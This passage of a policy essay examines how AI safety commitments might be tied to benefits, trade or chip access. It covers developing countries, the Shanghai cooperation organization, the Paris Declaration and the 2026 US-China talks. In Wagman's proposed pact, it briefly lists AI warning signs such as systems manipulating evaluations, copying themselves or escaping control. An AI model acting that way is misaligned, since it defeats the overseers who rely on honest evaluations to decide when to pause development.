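Recipients also have to trust the giver. Dennis and colleagues point out that a frontier state could renege on its promises. Countries that had built public services around the shared technology might then be more vulnerable than if they had never received it.

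The precedents are discouraging. O'Keefe notes that multilateral arms control bodies have persistently struggled with funding, and members of the Montreal Protocol left part of their bill unpaid every year. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data, and takes the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, as a model. The main provision requires rich members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but it sets no amount. A country could easily comply with such a clause and deliver very little.

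If the state offering benefits gained an overwhelming economic and military lead from its AI systems, it might also no longer care whether smaller states complied, and they would have no way to make it deliver the promised benefits.

One remedy is to hand over an asset at the start. GovAI, the research centre that published the menu by Dennis and colleagues, mentions an "AI Growth Bond", which would acquire shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. A government would find it harder to stop these payments than to cut an aid budget. But if the recipients own the shares outright, nobody can stop the dividends when a recipient breaks its safety commitments. More secure benefits are therefore less useful for enforcement. An independent body could hold the shares and suspend a country's dividends only after finding that the country had broken the rules. Both sides would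 have to trust that body's judgment, even though some of the evidence would be secret.

Trager and colleagues' certification scheme largely avoids the funding problem, since both sides gain from trade and nobody has to vote for a subsidy. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. That supports using trade as the inducement, although governments may also find trade treaties easier to keep for other reasons.

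Because the scheme certifies countries, customs officers need not examine how each product was made, but a car assembled in a certified country may still contain parts designed with AI in an uncertified one. As ordinary businesses adopt AI, a ban on goods that "embody" it would also come to cover most of an uncertified country's exports. A penalty that large would be a powerful reason to join, but importing countries would hesitate to impose it on a major supplier. As with carbon tariffs, a few small markets could not make the scheme work, but Scholefield and colleagues think it could become a powerful incentive if the leading AI states adopted it.

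### Rival offers in 2026

Developing countries now have more than one potential supplier of AI benefits. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that at least five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July.

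The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's stated aims include both wider access to AI and safe development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a communications body of mainly former Soviet states, lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

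President Xi Jinping announced more specific benefits the next day. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists promises of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres run with six regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, but the ministry's account does not tie any of the benefits to a safety rule that recipients must follow.

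These gifts are small. If 5,000 places were divided evenly among about 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year. China's open-weight models are probably worth much more. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) describes China's open-source models as appealing, especially across the developing world, and often cheaper than American ones. In the example, these models are the part of the outside offer most likely to raise it above 6.

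That part may stop growing. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the July conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes speculation that Chinese companies will soon be unable to keep publishing their models, because training is expensive and the risks of release increase with a model's power. She reads Xi's speech as a sign that China isn't ready to give up open source. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports of possible restrictions on access to the models. If the companies did stop publishing, their existing models would remain available, so the outside offer would lose value only as those models became outdated. A country also needs chips to run an open-weight model for millions of people, and a coalition that controls advanced chips can still offer them.

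The conditions on the American offer are not mainly about AI safety. In December 2025 the State Department announced Pax Silica, a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China on the supply chains behind AI. It has eleven signatory states, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. According to CEPA, an American think tank, Washington wants its partners to coordinate export controls and investment screening, even as it allows some sales of advanced chips to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had urged the administration to use chips as leverage to make deals with "geopolitical swing states".

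O'Keefe would use the same leverage to obtain safety regulation. But a government can offer only so many concessions, and if it uses some to obtain export controls against a rival, it has fewer left to offer in return for audits.

The threat of exclusion from American AI means little to governments that are already excluded. Of the seven countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in January 2025, five (Belarus, China, Iran, Russia and Venezuela) have signed the agreement for the Shanghai organization. The terms of a package could still make a difference for Indonesia or Brazil, which can deal with both sides. Schaefer finds China's offer more attractive than most of its earlier attempts to found technology organizations, but wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it has real traction.

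### Does conditional sharing entrench dependence?

Critics object that conditional benefits would keep poorer countries dependent on the states that provide the benefits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) starts from the imbalances of power within which a few countries develop and distribute AI. Dennis and colleagues describe how a deal could worsen these imbalances if a provider required recipients to use only its own cloud services or forbade them to develop competing models. Leading states could also use their control over AI to demand unrelated concessions, as some countries have done with oil.

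Hawaii's sugar planters faced the same hold-up problem. A country that reorganizes its tax office, hospitals and schools around a foreign AI system has more to lose each year if it is cut off, so the provider can keep asking for more.

Defenders can reply that most countries will depend on foreign AI with or without an agreement. A government that buys access from an American or Chinese company today can lose it if the company changes its policy or a foreign government restricts exports. A treaty could protect that government better by stating what counts as a breach, who decides, and how much notice the provider must give. O'Keefe would also put recipient states "in the driver's seat" in choosing the benefits and have them help shape the whole package from the start.

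The reply is persuasive only if the treaty limits the provider. If the provider alone decides when a country has broken the rules, or can add conditions later, recipients have given it a new way to coerce them. Conditions confined to a short list of dangerous activities would leave a country free to build its own models for farming or local languages. Recipients could protect themselves further by insisting on the right to use several suppliers.

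Part of the objection remains even if the treaty is well written. Local engineers and data centres would make a country more independent, and therefore less afraid of losing the benefits. Cloud access is good for enforcement because the recipient depends on it and the provider can cut it off in an afternoon. Governments designing a package have to decide how much independence recipients should have, given that more independence weakens the incentive to comply. Developing countries and frontier states will probably disagree about how much is right.

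### A package, a framework convention or a declaration

Governments have so far preferred instruments that do not tie benefits to compliance. On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the United Nations General Assembly to explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) explains that such a treaty would establish principles and institutions and leave more detailed action for later, as the UN climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested an international body to set technical standards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

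A framework convention imposes few obligations, so it can attract members without offering them benefits in return. States can start meeting and building expertise before they agree on how many chips each will get. Balakrishnan said that any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models, but in the reported speech he did not promise them particular benefits.

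A package could follow later, as it did for the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention that required little beyond research and cooperation, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol with its trade ban. The 1992 climate convention was followed by the Kyoto Protocol, which had no such ban. A framework convention gives governments a place to negotiate a deal, but it doesn't provide one they want to make.

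The Paris Declaration is less formal still. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, independent evaluations, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, but the American developers Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

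Having companies sign is an advantage over a package among states, since the companies run the systems. But the declaration links no benefit to compliance, saying only that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety. Signatories will put evaluation tools and results in a public repository, which non-signatories can consult just as easily. This makes sense if the purpose is to spread good methods, but it gives nobody a reason to join. Some promises also require little change, such as the developers' promise to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

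Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed the declaration without being promised chips or money in return. Commitments that demand so little don't need to be part of a package, and tying them to benefits would only give governments something to haggle over. A package is worth considering only for commitments that a country would otherwise refuse, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, denying chips to a paying customer or stopping a national AI project that auditors consider too dangerous.

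## Linking AI safety to trade and chips between the United States and China

Promises to admit inspectors or stop a dangerous project matter most when they come from the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest AI models. Neither country would make such promises in return for subsidized access to AI, but each controls something the other needs. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles. In 2026 the two governments began discussing AI safety in the same talks as tariffs.

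### The September agreements

President Trump and President Xi paused their tariff war for a year when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China promised to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In May 2026 the leaders met in Beijing and agreed to set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Officials had met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but held no second round.

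Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, opened the new talks in New York on 20 September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. By 28 September the two governments had announced these results, among others:

- **AI:** a dialogue, with its next session in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.
- **Tariffs:** a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports in each direction, mostly goods such as toys and farm products. Li (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, reports that the Board of Trade still had to settle the terms.
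- **The truce:** a two-month extension, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.
- **Rare earths:** more work to return shipments to "appropriate levels", a phrase from the American statement quoted in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts on AI, which are almost identical. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither text limits what either country may build.

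The incident channel is also vague. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Bessent said he wanted a common understanding of risks such as runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. But two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

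### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". The second phrase is much narrower, since it could exclude a drone's choice of a single target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

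Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends an existing one. It probably requires little change from either side, because commanders already have good reasons to want control over when a war starts.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later the session was still due, and the post-summit remarks AsiaOne reports don't mention one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the dialogue.

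### A shared agenda without a condition

Issues are linked only if negotiators make agreement on one conditional on another. Two governments can discuss AI and soybeans on the same day without linking them.

There are signs that the AI talks are linked to trade. Li reports that China's commerce ministry says the AI dialogue sits "under" the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, with He and Bessent leading both. *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Axios story, says the New York agenda combined AI, trade and rare earths. But it also quotes a senior American official who gives a simpler explanation, that Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer run China policy anyway.

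Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). The US Commerce Department then tightened those controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. If China had made its cooperation on AI safety depend on chip policy, this would have been an obvious moment to withdraw it. But Xi met Trump as planned, and Bessent returned with the understanding on military AI.

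A private condition is still possible, since Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey stayed secret for years. Several kinds of evidence would point to one:

- An official describes the exchange. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China were part of a deal on rare-earth magnets.
- Each government delivers its part only when the other does.
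- A government suspends talks on one issue and blames another. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.
- Negotiating records show a government accepting worse terms on one issue to get better terms on another.

The trade truce passes the second test because the two countries already trade some export controls for each other. On 9 November China extended its suspension of tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American entities, while the United States extended its suspension of a rule that would widen its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted firms (Ma 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs*). The two countries have not publicly traded any export controls for AI safety.

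### What chips and rare earths are worth in a bargain

Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips used to rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

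The rule gives the United States something new to offer, but China may not see lifting it as a concession, because that would only give back what Chinese companies had before. The rule worsened China's no-deal outcome, which is what the earlier test uses to tell threats from offers.

It is also uncertain how much the Chinese government would concede in exchange for American chips. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was building its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Moonshot would presumably like American computing power now, while officials in Beijing may prefer to protect the market for domestic chips. A negotiator would need to know whose preference determines China's position.

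Congress may limit the president's power to relax chip controls. In early December 2026, it was considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. If Congress wrote controls into law without a waiver, the president could not relax them in exchange for a safety deal, and they would be as awkward to bargain with as the Jackson–Vanik amendment on Soviet emigration. A waiver for countries that accept inspections would make an offer to relax the controls more credible, because China would know that Congress had approved the exchange in advance.

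China's leverage comes from its rare earth exports, which it restricted in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year* reports that in May 2026 China promised to address American concerns about shortages and about limits on processing equipment. In September, almost a year after China had agreed to drop the controls, the two sides were still working on shipment levels. A government that issues export licences can formally keep its promise while approving shipments slowly.

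Manufacturers use up rare earths and need more each month, while a chip works for years after delivery. If the two countries traded one for the other and the deal collapsed, China could renew its pressure at once by stopping shipments, but the United States could not get its chips back. Both kinds of leverage will probably weaken as China makes better chips and other countries build rare earth refineries.

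### The case for trading controls for safety

Suppose relief from chip controls would be worth 6 to China and leave the United States 5 worse off through lost advantage. Verified safety commitments by China would be worth 8 to the United States and leave China 3 worse off. Neither country would make its concession alone, but if they trade concessions, each ends up 3 better off.

The case for offering chips is that they are scarce, China's AI companies want them, and they would help the people who would have to accept limits more than any tariff cut. There is also a case for offering them soon, because if Chinese chips catch up in five years, the United States could no longer trade relief from its export controls for concessions, whereas inspections that had already begun might continue.

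Chips could also make inspection easier. If the United States allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power in agreed data centres, it could require the operators to report very large training runs and cut off the service after a breach, which it can't do with chips it has sold. The remote-access rule already requires a licence for such arrangements, so officials could in principle attach safety conditions to it. These conditions would cover only the rented computing power, so a company could still run a forbidden project on chips at home.

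### The case against

The main objection to this linkage is that chip controls exist to limit what China can build. Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On this view, relaxing the controls would weaken a limit that works without China's cooperation in exchange for one that requires it.

The controls may be less effective than that suggests, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading companies despite them. But if the controls are weak, relief from them is also worth less to China, so they are most useful to the United States in a bargain when it would lose the most by lifting them.

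A second difficulty is that the United States would bear its loss whether or not China complied. If China keeps its commitments with probability *q*, and broken commitments are worth nothing, selling chips is worth 8*q* − 5 to the United States, so it needs to be more than 62.5% confident that China will comply. If it instead rents out computing power and cuts off access when it discovers a breach, its loss from a breached deal might be only 2. The deal is then worth 8*q* − 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 2, and the United States needs to be only more than 40% confident.

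That advantage disappears if the United States never discovers the breach. It is easier for inspectors to count the chips in a building than to find out what a company has trained on them, and a dangerous project might be running in a data centre that no inspector knows about.

Finally, the United States might trade chips for cooperation that China would have given anyway. The former officials in Chow's article argue that safety talks serve American security in their own right, because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China has its own reasons to avoid an accident with an AI system. Such a trade would also give China a reason to withhold further cooperation until it gets another concession.

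This objection is strong against offering concessions for an incident channel, which helps both countries and requires little of them. It is much weaker against offering concessions for inspections or a pause in training, which China would be unlikely to accept without getting something in return.

### A pact that does not rest on trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that such a pact need not wait for better relations. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering. Wagman's starting point is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States falls behind, and the same holds in reverse. Restraint makes sense for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

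The two governments disagree about surveillance, censorship and military uses of AI, so Wagman would leave those out. The pact would cover only catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves or help make biological weapons. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, which could include a rapid increase in the amount of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

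Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks that cheating be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". A larger penalty can partly make up for a lower chance of detection, and vice versa. If *p* is the chance of catching a cheater, *L* its loss if caught and *G* its gain from cheating, a country does better by complying when *pL* is greater than *G*. For a gain of 3, a 50% chance of detection requires a loss above 6, while a 20% chance requires a loss above 15.

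Part of that loss would come from the other side ending its own restraint. Losing trade or access to chips could make up the rest, which is the best reason to link them to safety. With better monitoring, the pact would need less linkage.

Some of the warning signs are easier to see than others. A rival might notice a huge new data centre from its power supply, but how much research an AI system does by itself is known mainly to the company that runs it. The two governments could also disagree about whether a sign had appeared, particularly if the pause would hurt only one of them.

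A more immediate problem is that neither government is asking for restraint. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. That month China's foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against spreading panic. Wagman's design is meant for two governments that want restraint but fear being cheated. A package helps only if at least one government wants the other's restraint enough to give something up for it.

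### Three designs and one tariff dispute

If the two governments did reach that point, they could put AI safety inside a trade deal or in a separate agreement. They could also write a separate agreement and let each side add trade rewards that it can withdraw without ending the safety obligations. Including AI safety in a trade deal is plausible, because Bessent said in September that he was exploring "a bigger deal" instead of a series of smaller ones, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

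Suppose Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and fail to renew the trade truce. It lapses on 10 January, the United States raises tariffs, and China restricts rare earth exports again.

Which agreements survive the tariff dispute depends partly on how demanding the safety agreement is. Under the earlier enforcement condition, with δ at 0.5, an agreement holds if the one-time gain from cheating (D) is no larger than the yearly loss once cooperation ends (P). In this example, a modest safety agreement, such as an incident channel, has a D of 1 and a P of 2, while a demanding one, such as inspected limits on training, has a D of 3 and a P of 2. The trade truce has a D of 4 and a P of 7. Optional rewards, if any, add 2 to the safety agreement's P. The tariff dispute then raises the truce's D to 9.

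| Design | Modest agreement before the dispute | After | Demanding agreement before the dispute | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the trade deal | Holds (5 against 9) | Ends (10 against 9) | Holds (7 against 9) | Ends (12 against 9) |
| Separate | Holds (1 against 2) | Holds (1 against 2) | Never holds (3 against 2) | – |
| Separate, with optional rewards | Holds (1 against 4) | Holds (1 against 2) | Holds (3 against 4) | Ends if the rewards stop (3 against 2) |

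The trade deal can support demanding commitments because the truce has more enforcement power than its trade terms need, but if the truce ends, every commitment in the deal ends with it. This deal is also the hardest of the three to sign. Bessent complained in September that China was behind on a pledge to buy American farm products other than soybeans. In a single package, that dispute could delay inspections of data centres, much as disagreement over missile defences at Reykjavik held up nuclear cuts that both leaders wanted.

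A separate agreement protects the modest commitments but does not help with the demanding ones. The third design does at least as well as the other two in every column. But as the last column shows, if the countries comply only because of the rewards, the agreement is as exposed to a trade war as it would have been inside the trade deal. The countries could promise to end the rewards only in response to a safety breach, but an American president would find that promise hard to keep if Chinese restrictions on rare earths were closing car factories.

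The numbers also depend on governments judging each agreement on its own merits once the treaties are separate. China has not always done so. In August 2022, it suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, although no agreement tied the talks to Taiwan. Climate talks resumed after about three months, but high-level military contacts took more than a year to resume. Separate agreements make it possible for cooperation to survive a dispute but do not guarantee it.

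Even so, the third design looks best for these two countries, provided that the core agreement includes only commitments each would keep without a reward. At present, those are probably incident alerts, shared testing methods and human control of major military decisions. Inspections and limits on training would need rewards, preferably rented computing power, and both sides would have to plan for losing them.

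The incident channel does not yet have this protection. China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue under the trade consultations, and the same two officials lead both. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that follow-up will go through the trade mechanism. If the truce collapsed in January, the officials responsible for warning each other about a runaway AI system might have just stopped talking. The two governments could reduce that risk by giving the channel its own staff and stating that it stays open whatever happens to tariffs.
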